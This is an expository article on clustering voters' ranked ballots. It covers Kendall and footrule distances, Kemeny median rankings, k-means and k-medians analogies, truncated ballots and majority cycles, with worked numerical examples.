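# Clustering voters' rankings: finding groups and their consensus rankings, and how this differs from k-means

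## Ranked votes, clusters and centres

Rank-based clustering describes an electorate whose members hold several distinct views. It takes ballots on which voters rank the same candidates, sorts the voters into groups, and gives each group a ranking to represent its ballots. Duchin and Tapp (2026), for example, used it in *Metric Geometry for Ranking-Based Voting* to look for blocs of voters in more than 1,000 Scottish local elections. The subject lies between voting theory, which usually merges many rankings into one, and cluster analysis, the branch of statistics that sorts data into groups of similar items. The best-known clustering procedure, k-means, works on numbers, and most of the ideas that rankings require are easier to understand with numbers first.

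### Rankings and profiles

A ranking is a complete order of the candidates from best to worst, without ties. With four candidates A, B, C and D, the ranking BADC puts B first and C last. In general, there are m candidates, n voters and k groups.

A profile is the collection of all n voters' rankings, repeats included, so if forty people cast BADC, it appears forty times. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, defines a profile as an assignment of rankings to voters, which also records who cast which ballot. Duchin and Tapp keep only the ballots and their counts, which is enough for clustering because the methods use no other information about voters.

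The number of possible rankings grows very fast with the number of candidates. Any of the m candidates can come first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on, which gives m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings, written m! ("m factorial"). Three candidates allow 6 rankings, five allow 120, eight allow 40,320, ten allow 3,628,800 and twenty allow more than two quintillion. Many elections also accept truncated ballots, which rank only some candidates and leave the rest tied below them. Duchin and Tapp show that including these ballots multiplies the total by about 1.7. With four candidates there are 40 different ballots instead of 24, excluding the blank ballot and treating a ballot that ranks three of the four as complete.

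If 100,000 people rank ten candidates and no two rankings are identical, their ballots still cover less than 3 per cent of the possible rankings. Grouping identical ballots therefore reveals little about how opinions are distributed when there are many candidates. A useful method has to identify ballots that are nearly the same, so it needs a measure of distance between rankings.

### Why one ranking may not be enough

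Suppose 51 voters cast ABCD and 49 cast the exact reverse, DCBA. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of candidate pairs they order differently, so these two rankings are at distance 6. A standard choice of consensus is a Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total Kendall distance to the voters' rankings. Here it is ABCD, with a total of 49 × 6 = 294. This consensus matches the larger group's ranking exactly but reverses every pairwise preference of the other 49 voters.

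If one voter changes sides, the camps are equal. Whichever way a ranking orders a given pair, 50 voters disagree with it, so all 24 rankings have the same total of 6 × 50 = 300. BADC, which nobody cast, scores as well as either camp's own ballot. The criterion no longer distinguishes between rankings, even though the electorate is easy to describe, with half the voters ranking ABCD and half DCBA. Using both of these rankings, and measuring each voter against the nearer one, reduces the total from 300 to zero.

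Clustering involves choosing both which voters belong in the same group and what represents each group, called its centre. The centre is a ranking in rank-based clustering and an average in k-means. The two choices depend on each other, and neither the groups nor the centres are known at the start. If we knew the groups, we could look for the best centre of each one separately, and if we knew the centres, we could assign each voter to the nearest one.

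*Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, the 1967 paper by MacQueen that gave k-means its name, illustrates the aim of clustering with two colleagues. One sees a data point and can send the other only one of k messages. The other must then act as if the point were a fixed value agreed for that message, and the pair incur a penalty that grows with the error. Choosing which message to send for each point groups the points, and choosing the value for each message sets the centres. The same setup applies to elections if the data point is a ballot and the agreed value is a ranking.

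### k-means on ordinary numbers

In k-means the penalty is the squared distance. The analyst fixes k in advance and looks for the groups and centres that make this total as small as possible:

cost = the sum, over all points x, of (x − c)², where c is the centre of the group that x belongs to.

When each point is a list of several numbers, the squared distance adds up the squared differences in each coordinate.

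Under this cost the best centre for a group is always its mean. For a group of s points with mean a, and any other proposed centre c, a line of algebra gives

sum of (x − c)² = sum of (x − a)² + s(c − a)².

The last term is the amount added to the sum of squared distances when the centre is not the mean, and it is zero only when c = a. The points 1, 2 and 3 have mean 2, and their squared distances from it sum to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Moving the centre to 3 raises the sum to 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is the original 2 plus 3 × 1².

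That gives the best centres for fixed groups. *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis* (Bock, 2008) also states that, for fixed centres, assigning each point to its nearest centre gives the lowest possible cost. The alternating algorithm uses these two facts in turn, starting with k centres, often chosen at random, and then repeating two steps.

1. Assign each point to the nearest centre.
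2. Move each centre to the mean of the points now assigned to it.

The algorithm stops when a full round changes nothing. With a fixed rule for ties, it must eventually stop, because neither step can increase the objective and there are only finitely many ways to divide n points into k groups.

This example runs k-means with k = 2 on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, starting from poorly chosen centres at 1 and 2. Only the number 1 is nearest to the first centre, so the other five go to the second. The sum of squared distances from the numbers to their centres is 246, nearly all of it from 10, 11 and 12. The second centre then moves to the mean of its group, 7.6, which reduces the sum to 89.2. The numbers 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they change groups and the sum falls to 41.68. The centres then move to the means of the new groups, 2 and 11. Each group now contributes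 1 + 0 + 1, for a total of 4. Another round changes neither the groups nor the centres.

A single centre for all six numbers would be 6.5, in the gap between the groups, and the sum of squared distances to it would be 125.5. Similarly, a single consensus ranking for separate groups of voters can fail to describe any of them.

The algorithm ends at 2 and 11 whichever two of these six numbers are the starting centres. This tends to happen when the groups are compact and far apart. In general, the algorithm finds a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve, though a better one may exist. MacQueen gives a small example with four points at the corners of a rectangle slightly longer than it is wide. If the sides are 5 and 4, the best two groups pair the corners at the ends of each short side, and the squared distances from the points to their centres sum to 16. But if the centres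 start at the midpoints of the two long sides, each corner is nearest to the midpoint of its own long side, which is already the mean of the two corners assigned to it. The algorithm then stops at once, with a sum of 25.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many different starts and keep the result with the least spread within groups. Viappiani (2015), in *Characterization of Scoring Rules with Distances*, gives 10 or 20 runs as typical. Restarts make a good result more likely but don't prove that it is the best one. How much the start matters depends on the data. MacQueen ran a one-pass version of the procedure three times on 250 points with k = 18, shuffling the points each time, and the spread within groups differed by at most 7 per cent between runs. When the clusters were well separated, the groupings were nearly identical, and the small differences came from points lying between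 clusters. Large changes between runs are some reason to doubt that the data contain k distinct groups.

### Mean and median

The mean is the right centre only because k-means squares the distances. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 9 have a mean of 4 and a median, or middle value, of 2.

| Centre | Sum of squared distances | Sum of plain distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 4 | 9 + 4 + 25 = 38 | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |
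| Median, 2 | 1 + 0 + 49 = 50 | 1 + 0 + 7 = 8 |

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the points, and the median minimises the sum of unsquared distances. For the points 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2. Moving the centre slightly right from 2 brings it closer to 9 but further from 1 and 2, so the sum of unsquared distances goes up. Moving it left also increases the sum, because it gets closer to 1 but further from 2 and 9. Only the number of points on each side matters, not how far away they are. Changing the 9 to 90 therefore leaves the median at 2, but it raises the mean from 4 to 31 because squaring gives distant points much more influence.

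MacQueen gives a single definition that covers both centres and requires only a distance between data points, not arithmetic on them. For a chosen power r, the centre is the point that minimises the sum of its distances to the data, each raised to the power r. On a line, r = 2 gives the mean and r = 1 the median. As r grows without limit, the centre approaches the midpoint between the two extreme values, which is 5 for the numbers above. The definition matters for voting because averaging two rankings does not give a third ranking, but the number of pairs on which they disagree can serve as the distance.

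The Kemeny ranking is the case r = 1 with Kendall distance, so it is a kind of median, and statisticians call it a median ranking. Like the median of an even number of points, it may not be unique. For example, every value between 1 and 2 has the same total distance to those two numbers, and all 24 rankings tie for the evenly split electorate above.

The alternating algorithm also works with medians. Step 1 stays the same, because the nearest centre is the same whether or not the distances are squared. Step 2 moves each centre to the median of its group instead of the mean. Neither step can increase the total plain distance, so the algorithm halts for the same reason as before. Using means would turn it back into k-means, which also halts but can increase the total plain distance along the way. For example, in the group 1, 2, 9, moving the centre from the median, 2, to the mean, 4, raises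 that total from 8 to 10.

### A short history

Research on rankings and research on clusters began separately, within a few years of each other. In 1957 the statistician Colin Mallows described probability distributions over rankings that have a central ranking and make other rankings less likely the more they disagree with it. Two years later the mathematician John Kemeny studied the same kind of data without using probabilities. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (2018) credits him with the version of consensus that minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the ballots. In the simplest Mallows model, every extra disagreement multiplies a ballot's probability by the same factor, so the central ranking that makes the observed ballots most probable is the one with the fewest total disagreements. *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) states that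 estimating the central ranking by maximum likelihood is the same problem as finding the consensus.

k-means has more parents. Bock traces its cost function to Tore Dalenius, who in 1950 wanted to divide a population into strata, by income for instance, so that a sample would give the most accurate average. Hugo Steinhaus described the alternating procedure for several dimensions in 1956, with the division of a solid body into parts as the motivating problem. Stuart Lloyd of Bell Laboratories presented a one-dimensional version in 1957, though it reached print only as Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*. Lloyd's problem was to transmit a voltage by sending only a label for the range it fell in, which is MacQueen's message story in electrical form. The paper shows that the best value for a range is its centre of mass and that the best boundaries lie midway between neighbouring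 values. It also warns that several local minima may exist, and Lloyd reports having found no condition that guarantees the best one. Edward Forgy proposed the version for a finite set of data points in 1965. MacQueen's name for the method, coined two years later, originally belonged to a procedure that takes the points one at a time and updates the nearest mean after each.

Researchers began using centres other than averages early on. According to Bock, F. E. Maranzana grouped factories around supply points in 1963 to minimise the cost of road transport, and each supply point had to be one of the factories. The best centre among the items in the data is now called a medoid. For voters, it is the best centre among the ballots cast. MacQueen proposed k-means for any space with a distance in the last section of his paper, and by the 1970s researchers around Edwin Diday had developed the general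 scheme in many directions. Bock includes order relations, or rankings, in his list of possible centres.

Researchers combined the two lines of work in the 2000s. Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues adapted the alternating algorithm to rankings in 2005, and Viappiani later built on their method with distances that make the centres quick to compute. In 2007 Ludwig Busse and colleagues took a probabilistic approach and clustered ballots by fitting Mallows models. Choosing k rankings to minimise the sum of voters' Kendall distances to the nearest one is now called the k-Kemeny problem. In 2023 Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues used this minimum sum to measure how diverse or polarised an electorate is. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) instead finds several consensus rankings by growing a decision tree that repeatedly splits the rankings by whether they place one given candidate above another. It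 summarises the electorate by a probability distribution over consensus rankings rather than a single median.

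## Counting the disagreements between two rankings

ABCD and BDAC agree on three of the six pairs of candidates, since both put A above C and both put B above C and D. They disagree about A and B, about A and D, and about C and D, so their Kendall distance is 3.

The number of disagreements is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates that turns one ranking into the other. For example, three swaps turn ABCD into BACD, then BADC, then BDAC, and no shorter sequence turns ABCD into BDAC. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) define Kendall distance this way in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*.

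The two definitions give the same number for any two rankings. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so removing three disagreements takes at least three swaps. Three are also enough, because as long as the rankings differ, at least one pair of neighbours in the first is in the opposite order in the second, and swapping that pair removes one disagreement without creating another. If every pair of neighbours in the first were in the same order in the second, the second would also put the first one's winner above its runner-up, the runner-up above the third candidate and so on, and the two rankings would be identical. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) point out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that bubble sort, which sorts a list by swapping neighbours, makes exactly this many swaps.

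With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a ranking disagrees with its own reverse on all of them. The maximum distance is therefore 6 for four candidates and 45 for ten. The distance is often named after Kendall's tau, a correlation coefficient that rescales the count so that identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. ABCD and BDAC disagree on half the pairs, so they score 0.

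A ranking can also be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of candidates. The pairs go in a fixed order, such as AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, and each entry is +1 if the ranking puts the first-named candidate higher and −1 if it puts the second higher. In these pairwise coordinates, ABCD is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and BDAC is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1). Two rankings' entries differ by 2 for each pair they disagree on, so the Kendall distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

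### Distances based on positions

Position coordinates give each candidate's place in a ranking. With the candidates in alphabetical order, ABCD is (1, 2, 3, 4) and BDAC is (3, 1, 4, 2). Spearman's footrule adds up the number of places each candidate moves between the two rankings, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. The squared distance, also named after Spearman, adds up the squares of these numbers, which gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10.

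Charles Spearman treated ranks as ordinary numbers so that he could apply the standard correlation formula. Mirkin and Fenner (2016), in *Tied Rankings, Ordered Partitions, and Weak Orders*, say that this had no theoretical foundation for judgements that are not quantities. In 1938 Maurice Kendall replaced the ranks with a table showing which items precede which others. The pairwise coordinates above come from this table.

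The three distances can order the same ballots differently. This table measures five rankings against ABCD.

| Ranking | Kendall | Footrule | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDAC | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| BCDA | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| DBCA | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| CDAB | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| DCBA | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Kendall distance counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings order differently. The footrule instead adds up how many places each candidate moves, so it puts CDAB and the full reversal DCBA at the same distance from ABCD. Both totals are eight, the maximum for four candidates, even though CDAB still has A above B and C above D. The footrule also puts DBCA, which swaps the first and last candidates, closer to ABCD than CDAB is, whereas Kendall distance puts CDAB closer.

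The squared distance is a weighted count of the pairs that the two rankings order differently. Each pair's weight is twice the number of places between its candidates in ABCD. For BDAC, the disputed pairs AB, AD and CD are 1, 3 and 1 places apart, so the squared distance is 2 × (1 + 3 + 1) = 10. Reversing A and D thus counts three times as much as reversing A and B. That is reasonable if a gap in position reflects strength of preference, which a ranked ballot doesn't record. The squared distance also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The squared distance from ABC to BCA is 6, but going through BAC gives 2 + 2 = 4.

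Kendall distance and the footrule stay close to each other in size. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, state the classic result, which Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977:

Kendall ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × Kendall.

Swapping two neighbours moves each candidate one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule, which gives the upper bound. BDAC reaches this bound, with a footrule of 6 and a Kendall distance of 3. For the lower bound, Duchin and Tapp exchange candidates that need not be neighbours. Exchanging two candidates k places apart adds 2k to the footrule and can be done in 2k − 1 neighbour swaps. Such exchanges can turn any ranking into any other without ever moving a candidate away from its final position. The footrule is then the sum of the 2k terms, and the Kendall distance is at most the sum of the 2k − 1 terms. For two random rankings of many candidates,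 the footrule is on average about a third larger than the Kendall distance.

These bounds limit how much the choice between the two distances can affect a clustering. Duchin and Tapp consider a profile with two camps in which every ballot lies within a distance r of its own camp's centre. They prove that if the centres are far enough apart, the pair of centres with the lowest total distance splits the voters into the same two camps under either measure. For camps of equal size, a separation of more than 26r is enough. With ten candidates, no two rankings are more than 45 apart, so for complete rankings the guarantee applies only when every ballot is within one swap of its camp's centre. Few real electorates meet this condition, and for the rest the effect of the choice can be determined only by comparing the two distances on actual ballots.

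### Disagreements at the top and at the bottom

Kendall distance gives every disagreement the same weight, wherever it occurs on the ballot. Farnoud and Milenkovic illustrate the problem with a published ranking of the best cities to live in, which begins Melbourne, Vienna, Vancouver, Toronto, Calgary. Swapping Toronto and Calgary changes the ranking by a distance of 1, and so does swapping Melbourne and Vienna, although only the second swap changes the winner. Position-based distances don't distinguish the two swaps either, since the footrule and the squared distance are both 2 in each case.

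Farnoud and Milenkovic address this by giving each neighbour swap a weight that depends on its position, and defining the distance as the smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps that turns one ranking into the other. In their example, a swap at the top has weight 1, and each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by 0.9. Swapping Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth place, then has a weight of about 0.73. (The paper prints 0.66, which is the weight one place further down.) Kumar and Vassilvitskii let the weight depend on the candidates as well as the position, so that swapping two very similar candidates adds little to the distance.

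Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, extend the count from pairs to larger sets of candidates. They count every set, up to a chosen size, in which the two rankings have different top choices. With sets of two and three, ACB is at distance 1 from ABC, but BAC is at distance 2, because its top choice differs in both {A, B} and {A, B, C}. This can change the consensus. Suppose 49 voters cast ABC, 48 cast CBA and 3 cast BCA. BCA has the smallest total Kendall distance, 146 against 150 for ABC, even though B is the first choice of only three people. Adding the three-candidate set gives ABC the smallest total, 201, and raises BCA's to 243.

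The equal treatment of top and bottom follows from assumptions that look harmless on their own. In 1962 Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell set out conditions that a distance between rankings should meet and proved that only one distance meets them all. Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*, list four:

1. The distance is a metric. It is zero only between identical rankings, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, with equality exactly when the middle ranking lies between the other two.
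2. Relabelling the candidates changes no distance.
3. If two rankings agree except on a run of consecutive candidates, the distance depends only on that run.
4. The smallest positive distance is 1.

For rankings without ties, "between" means that on every pair the middle ranking agrees with at least one of the other two.

The third condition plainly rules out extra weight for the top. Farnoud and Milenkovic prove that, when there are no ties, the other conditions already imply the third, so dropping it doesn't allow such weights. An example with three candidates shows why. One route from CBA to ABC swaps the top two, then the bottom two, then the top two again, passing through BCA and BAC. Another starts with a swap of the bottom two and passes through CAB and ACB. Every ranking on both routes lies between the endpoints, so the steps of each route must add up to the distance from CBA to ABC.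 If a top swap adds t to the distance and a bottom swap adds b, then 2t + b = 2b + t, and so t = b.

Anyone who wants the top to matter more therefore has to weaken the first condition. Farnoud and Milenkovic require only that, when two rankings disagree on more than one pair, the distance between them equals the sum of their distances to at least one ranking in between. They also allow a distance of zero between rankings whose differences don't matter. Together with the relabelling condition, these requirements produce exactly the weighted Kendall distances. The weights still have to be chosen, and for elections Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest experiments on how heavily people penalise errors at different positions. The ordinary Kendall distance needs no such weights, which is a practical reason to use it even where the objection has merit.

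### Ties and truncated ballots

A ballot that ranks three of ten candidates leaves the other seven tied, which makes 21 tied pairs. Putting those seven in an arbitrary order would invent a preference for each pair. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) objects to Kumar and Vassilvitskii's weighted distance on the grounds that breaking ties arbitrarily is unacceptable when many items share a score.

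The alternative is to count ties separately. Two ballots have a strong disagreement on a pair if they order it in opposite ways, and a weak disagreement if one orders the pair and the other has a tie. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008), in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*, give the standard family of distances, which has a penalty p between 0 and 1:

K(p) = strong disagreements + p × weak disagreements.

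In an election with candidates A to E, the truncated ballot (A, B, C) leaves D and E tied at the bottom, and (A, E) leaves B, C and D tied there. Both ballots rank A first, so they agree on the four pairs that include A. They disagree strongly on BE and CE, because the first ranks B and C above E and the second ranks E above both. They disagree weakly on BC, BD and CD, which only the first ballot orders, and on DE, which only the second orders. K(p) is therefore 2 + 4p, or 4 when p = 1/2.

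The pair DE counts here because every voter ranks the same five candidates. Fagin and colleagues developed their version for search engines, where nobody knows the full set of pages, and they consider only items that appear in at least one list. That rule would exclude D and lower the distance at p = 1/2 to 2.5. They give the lack of a fixed set as one reason why several of their measures are not metrics.

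With a fixed set of candidates, K(p) is a metric when p is at least 1/2. Below 1/2, the triangle inequality can fail even for one pair of candidates, because going from "A above B" to "B above A" through a tie gives a total distance of 2p, which is less than the direct distance of 1. When p is at least 1/2, the inequality holds for each pair, so it holds for the sum. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports the full result, due to Fagin and others in 2006. For p between 0 and 1/2, K(p) satisfies only a relaxed triangle inequality, and at p = 0 different ballots can be at distance zero.

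Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 the optimistic approach, because it counts only disagreements that are certain. This is awkward for grouping voters, because a ballot that ranks only A is then at distance zero from both ABCD and ADCB, although those two are 3 apart. Such a ballot fits equally well in any group whose centre starts with A.

At the other extreme, *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses p = 1, so a tie against a strict order counts as much as a reversal. When ballots have very different lengths, the difference in length then makes up a large part of the distance. The middle value, p = 1/2, is more common for elections. The formula in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) and Duchin and Tapp's formula both work out to this value.

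Kemeny and Snell's conditions for rankings with ties also lead to 1/2. A tie between A and B lies between the two strict orders, so the distances from the tie to each order must add up to the distance of a full reversal. These two distances are equal because relabelling the candidates doesn't change distances. Since the smallest distance must be 1, a weak disagreement counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, which gives twice K(1/2). The pairwise coordinates also extend to ties, with 0 for a tied pair. In a four-candidate election, the ballot (A, D) becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1), and K(1/2) is half the sum of absolute differences between two such lists.

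Duchin and Tapp also interpret K(1/2) as the expected Kendall distance when one random order of the candidates breaks all the ties on both ballots. Each weak disagreement then becomes a real disagreement half the time, and pairs tied on both ballots never do. Bansal and Fernández-Baca also describe a more cautious measure, the Hausdorff distance, which compares the sets of complete rankings that each ballot allows. It equals the number of strong disagreements plus the number of pairs tied only on one ballot or the number tied only on the other, whichever is larger. For (A, B, C) and (A, E), it is 2 + 3 = 5.

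All of these measures treat unranked candidates as tied. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* distinguishes candidates whom a voter considers tied from those whom the voter can't compare. Someone who ranks only A may dislike the others equally or may never have heard of them, but the truncated ballot is the same in both cases, so no value of p can distinguish them.

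### Distance as a path between ballots

Duchin and Tapp show that K(1/2) is also the length of the shortest path between two ballots in a graph. Their ballot graph has a point for every possible ballot and links between ballots that differ by one small change. If the change swaps two neighbouring ranked candidates, the link has length 1. Adding a candidate at the end of the ranked part breaks a tie with each candidate still unranked, so the link has length 1/2 for each of them. Removing the candidate follows the same link back. With ten candidates there are more than six million ballots, but each has at most ten neighbours.

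One shortest route from (A, B, C) to (A, E) starts by adding E, which costs 1/2 because only D remains unranked. Two swaps then move E to second place, giving (A, E, B, C). Removing C costs another 1/2 and removing B costs 1, for a total of 4, the same as before.

The footrule also requires a convention for assigning positions to unranked candidates. The pessimistic convention puts all of them in last place, m. The averaged convention gives each the mean of the remaining places, so that the positions on every ballot add up to the same total. In Duchin and Tapp's example with six candidates, the footrule between (A, B, D, F) and (B, C, A) is 12 under the pessimistic convention and 10 under the averaged one.

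Only the pessimistic footrule can be found by adding up small changes to a ballot. If the graph also allows swaps between ranked candidates k places apart, each with length k, its shortest paths give half the pessimistic footrule. The averaged footrule fails even for very short ballots. Suppose there are ten candidates, and one ballot ranks only A while another ranks only B. The averaged footrule between them is 10, because A and B each move five places and nobody else moves. But if a voter gets from the first ballot to the second by adding B, swapping the two and removing A, the other eight candidates also move down half a place and back up again, so the steps add up to 18. Under the pessimistic convention, the other eight stay in tenth place throughout, and both the direct distance and the sum of the steps are 18.

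The Diaconis–Graham bounds also hold between K(1/2) and the pessimistic footrule on truncated ballots, where ties occur only at the bottom. They fail if voters may tie candidates anywhere. Duchin and Tapp construct pairs of ballots with a large tied group at the top. As the group gets larger, K(1/2) grows but the pessimistic footrule stays at 4. The bounds still hold for the averaged footrule, so it is the safer choice for elections where voters may give several candidates the same rank.

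## Choosing one ranking to stand for a group

With Kendall distance, the obvious centre for a group of voters is its Kemeny ranking. A table of how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate is enough to find it.

*Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2009) uses an example in which three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA. Each entry below is the number of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate.

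| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – |

A ranking's total Kendall distance to the ballots is the number of voters who disagree with it on each pair, added up over all pairs. Two voters disagree with ABC about A and B, two about A and C, and none about B and C, so its total is 4. BAC differs from ABC only in the order of A and B, where three voters disagree instead of two, so its total is 5. BCA has a total of 6, and the other three rankings have totals of 9, 10 and 11. ABC has the smallest total, so it is the Kemeny ranking.

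The Borda ranking sorts the candidates by average position. B averages 1.6, A 1.8 and C 2.6, so the ranking is BAC. Sorting by the table's row totals gives the same order, because a row total counts how often voters put that candidate above a rival. B's total is 7 and A's is 6. Five of B's seven come from the comparison with C, since all five voters prefer B to C, and they put B ahead of A even though three of the five voters prefer A to B.

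The table of pairwise counts is enough to summarise a group, but not to decide how to divide it, because it doesn't record which preferences belong to the same voter. George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, give two groups of three voters with identical tables. The first group casts ABC, ABC and CBA, and the second casts ABC, BAC and CAB. Both have the Kemeny ranking ABC, at the same total distance from the ballots. But two centres describe the first group perfectly, while the second would need three because its ballots are all different.

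### Majority cycles

On every pair, at least the minority must disagree with the chosen ranking. If the ranking sides with the minority, the majority disagrees instead, which adds the difference between the two counts. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, writes the cost in this form:

cost = the sum of the minority counts + the margins of all majorities that the ranking goes against.

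For the five voters above, the minority counts are 2, 2 and 0. ABC agrees with the majority on every pair, so its total of 4 disagreements is the lowest possible.

Sometimes no ranking can reach this minimum. Suppose four voters cast ABC, three cast BCA and two cast CAB. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These majorities form a cycle, so every ranking goes against at least one of them. The minority counts sum to 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and the rankings have the following total disagreements with the voters:

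| Ranking | Majorities it goes against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | C over A (margin 1) | 10 |
| BCA | A over B (margin 3) | 12 |
| BAC | A over B (3), C over A (1) | 13 |
| CAB | B over C (margin 5) | 14 |
| ACB | B over C (5), C over A (1) | 15 |
| CBA | A over B (3), B over C (5) | 17 |

The Kemeny ranking is ABC, which contradicts only the narrowest majority. The Borda rule produces a tie between ABC and BAC here, because A and B have the same average position.

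With three candidates, reversing the narrowest majority in a cycle always gives a Kemeny ranking. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed a method for breaking cycles, but *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* points out that it gives consistent results only for three candidates. With more candidates, cycles can overlap, and reversing one slightly larger majority may break several at once.

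Majorities of more than two thirds rule out cycles. If more than two thirds of the voters prefer A to B and more than two thirds prefer B to C, then more than a third hold both preferences and so prefer A to C. Fewer than two thirds can then prefer C to A, so if every pair has a majority of more than two thirds, the majorities form a ranking. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) uses this fact to identify groups whose Kemeny ranking is easy to find. Exactly two thirds isn't enough, since three voters who cast ABC, BCA and CAB produce a cycle of 2-to-1 majorities.

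### The case for the Kemeny ranking

If there are no cycles and no tied pairs, exactly one ranking agrees with every majority, and by the cost formula it is the unique Kemeny ranking. It is easy to compute because each candidate's position is one more than the number of rivals who beat that candidate. *Ranking Median Regression* (Clémençon, Korba and Sibony, 2017) calls this the Copeland ranking.

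Other rules also follow the majorities when they are consistent. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, singled out the Kemeny rule with three conditions on rules that return one or more rankings:

1. Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike.
2. Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have some chosen rankings in common, the combined group gets exactly those rankings.
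3. The Condorcet condition: if a majority prefers A to B, no chosen ranking puts B immediately above A. If the pair is tied and the two are neighbours in a chosen ranking, swapping them gives another chosen ranking.

The Kemeny rule is the only one that meets all three conditions. It is consistent because the disagreements between a ranking and the voters add up across groups. If a ranking has the fewest disagreements in both groups, it has the fewest in total, and any ranking that falls short in either group has more. The third condition holds because swapping two neighbours changes the number of disagreements for that pair alone. The Borda rule meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since its ranking for the five voters puts B immediately above A.

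Consistency matters for clustering because two clusters with the same Kemeny ranking can merge without changing that ranking. Kemeny's rule is consistent for whole rankings but not for winners. Young and Levenglick also proved that no rule for picking winners can both be consistent and always elect a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head, when there is one.

A third argument is statistical. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) takes up Condorcet's idea that voters are trying to judge a correct ranking and sometimes make mistakes. If each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the errors are independent, then each extra disagreement with the correct ranking multiplies the probability of the ballots by (1 − p)/p. The simplest Mallows model has the same form, with (1 − p)/p as its spread parameter, so the Kemeny ranking makes the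 ballots most probable here too.

Young adds that finding the candidate most likely to be best is a separate problem, on which the Borda rule is sometimes more accurate. In the five-voter example, suppose that p is 0.55 and that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote. ABC is then the most likely correct ranking, at 29 per cent, with BAC next at 24 per cent. But B is more likely than A to be the best candidate, because the two rankings with B first, BAC and BCA, have a combined probability of 44 per cent, against 40 per cent for the two with A first. If p is 0.6 instead, ABC is still the most likely ranking, and A is narrowly the most likely to be best.

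Many elections have no correct ranking, because voters want different things. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young shows that, under suitable conditions, searching for a correct ranking and searching for a fair compromise both lead to the Kemeny rule. He characterises the rule by a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that other candidates not affect the order of any two. The weaker version requires only that candidates ranked consecutively keep their order if all the others drop out. The Kemeny rule meets this condition because a better order for those candidates alone would also reduce the whole ranking's total disagreement with the voters' rankings.

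### Ties and large blocs

A group can have several Kemeny rankings that look quite different. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) gives the example of three voters who cast ABCD, CADB and BCDA. The rankings ABCD, BCAD and CABD are tied, each with a total of 6 pairwise disagreements with the voters. These rankings all put D last, but each has a different winner. For two voters, every ranking that preserves the order of the pairs they agree on is a Kemeny ranking.

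Near-ties make the ranking unstable. George and Dimitrakakis construct profiles in which leaving out a single voter's answers can completely reverse the Kemeny ranking, even though the total distance from the ballots hardly changes. In the earlier example with 51 ballots for ABCD and 49 for DCBA, the total distance is 294 for the first ranking and 306 for its reverse. An unstable ranking is a sign that very different centres would fit the group almost equally well.

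If more than half the voters cast the same ranking, a majority agrees with it on every pair of candidates, so it is the only Kemeny ranking, whatever the other voters cast. The same holds for any other metric when the centre minimises the total distance. Moving the centre from the majority's ranking to another one, at distance d, adds d for every voter in the majority. By the triangle inequality, it saves at most d for each of the other voters, so the total increases. Avoiding this requires a different objective, such as the sum of squared Kendall distances, which behaves more like an average.

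### How hard it is to compute

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This means no known method is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

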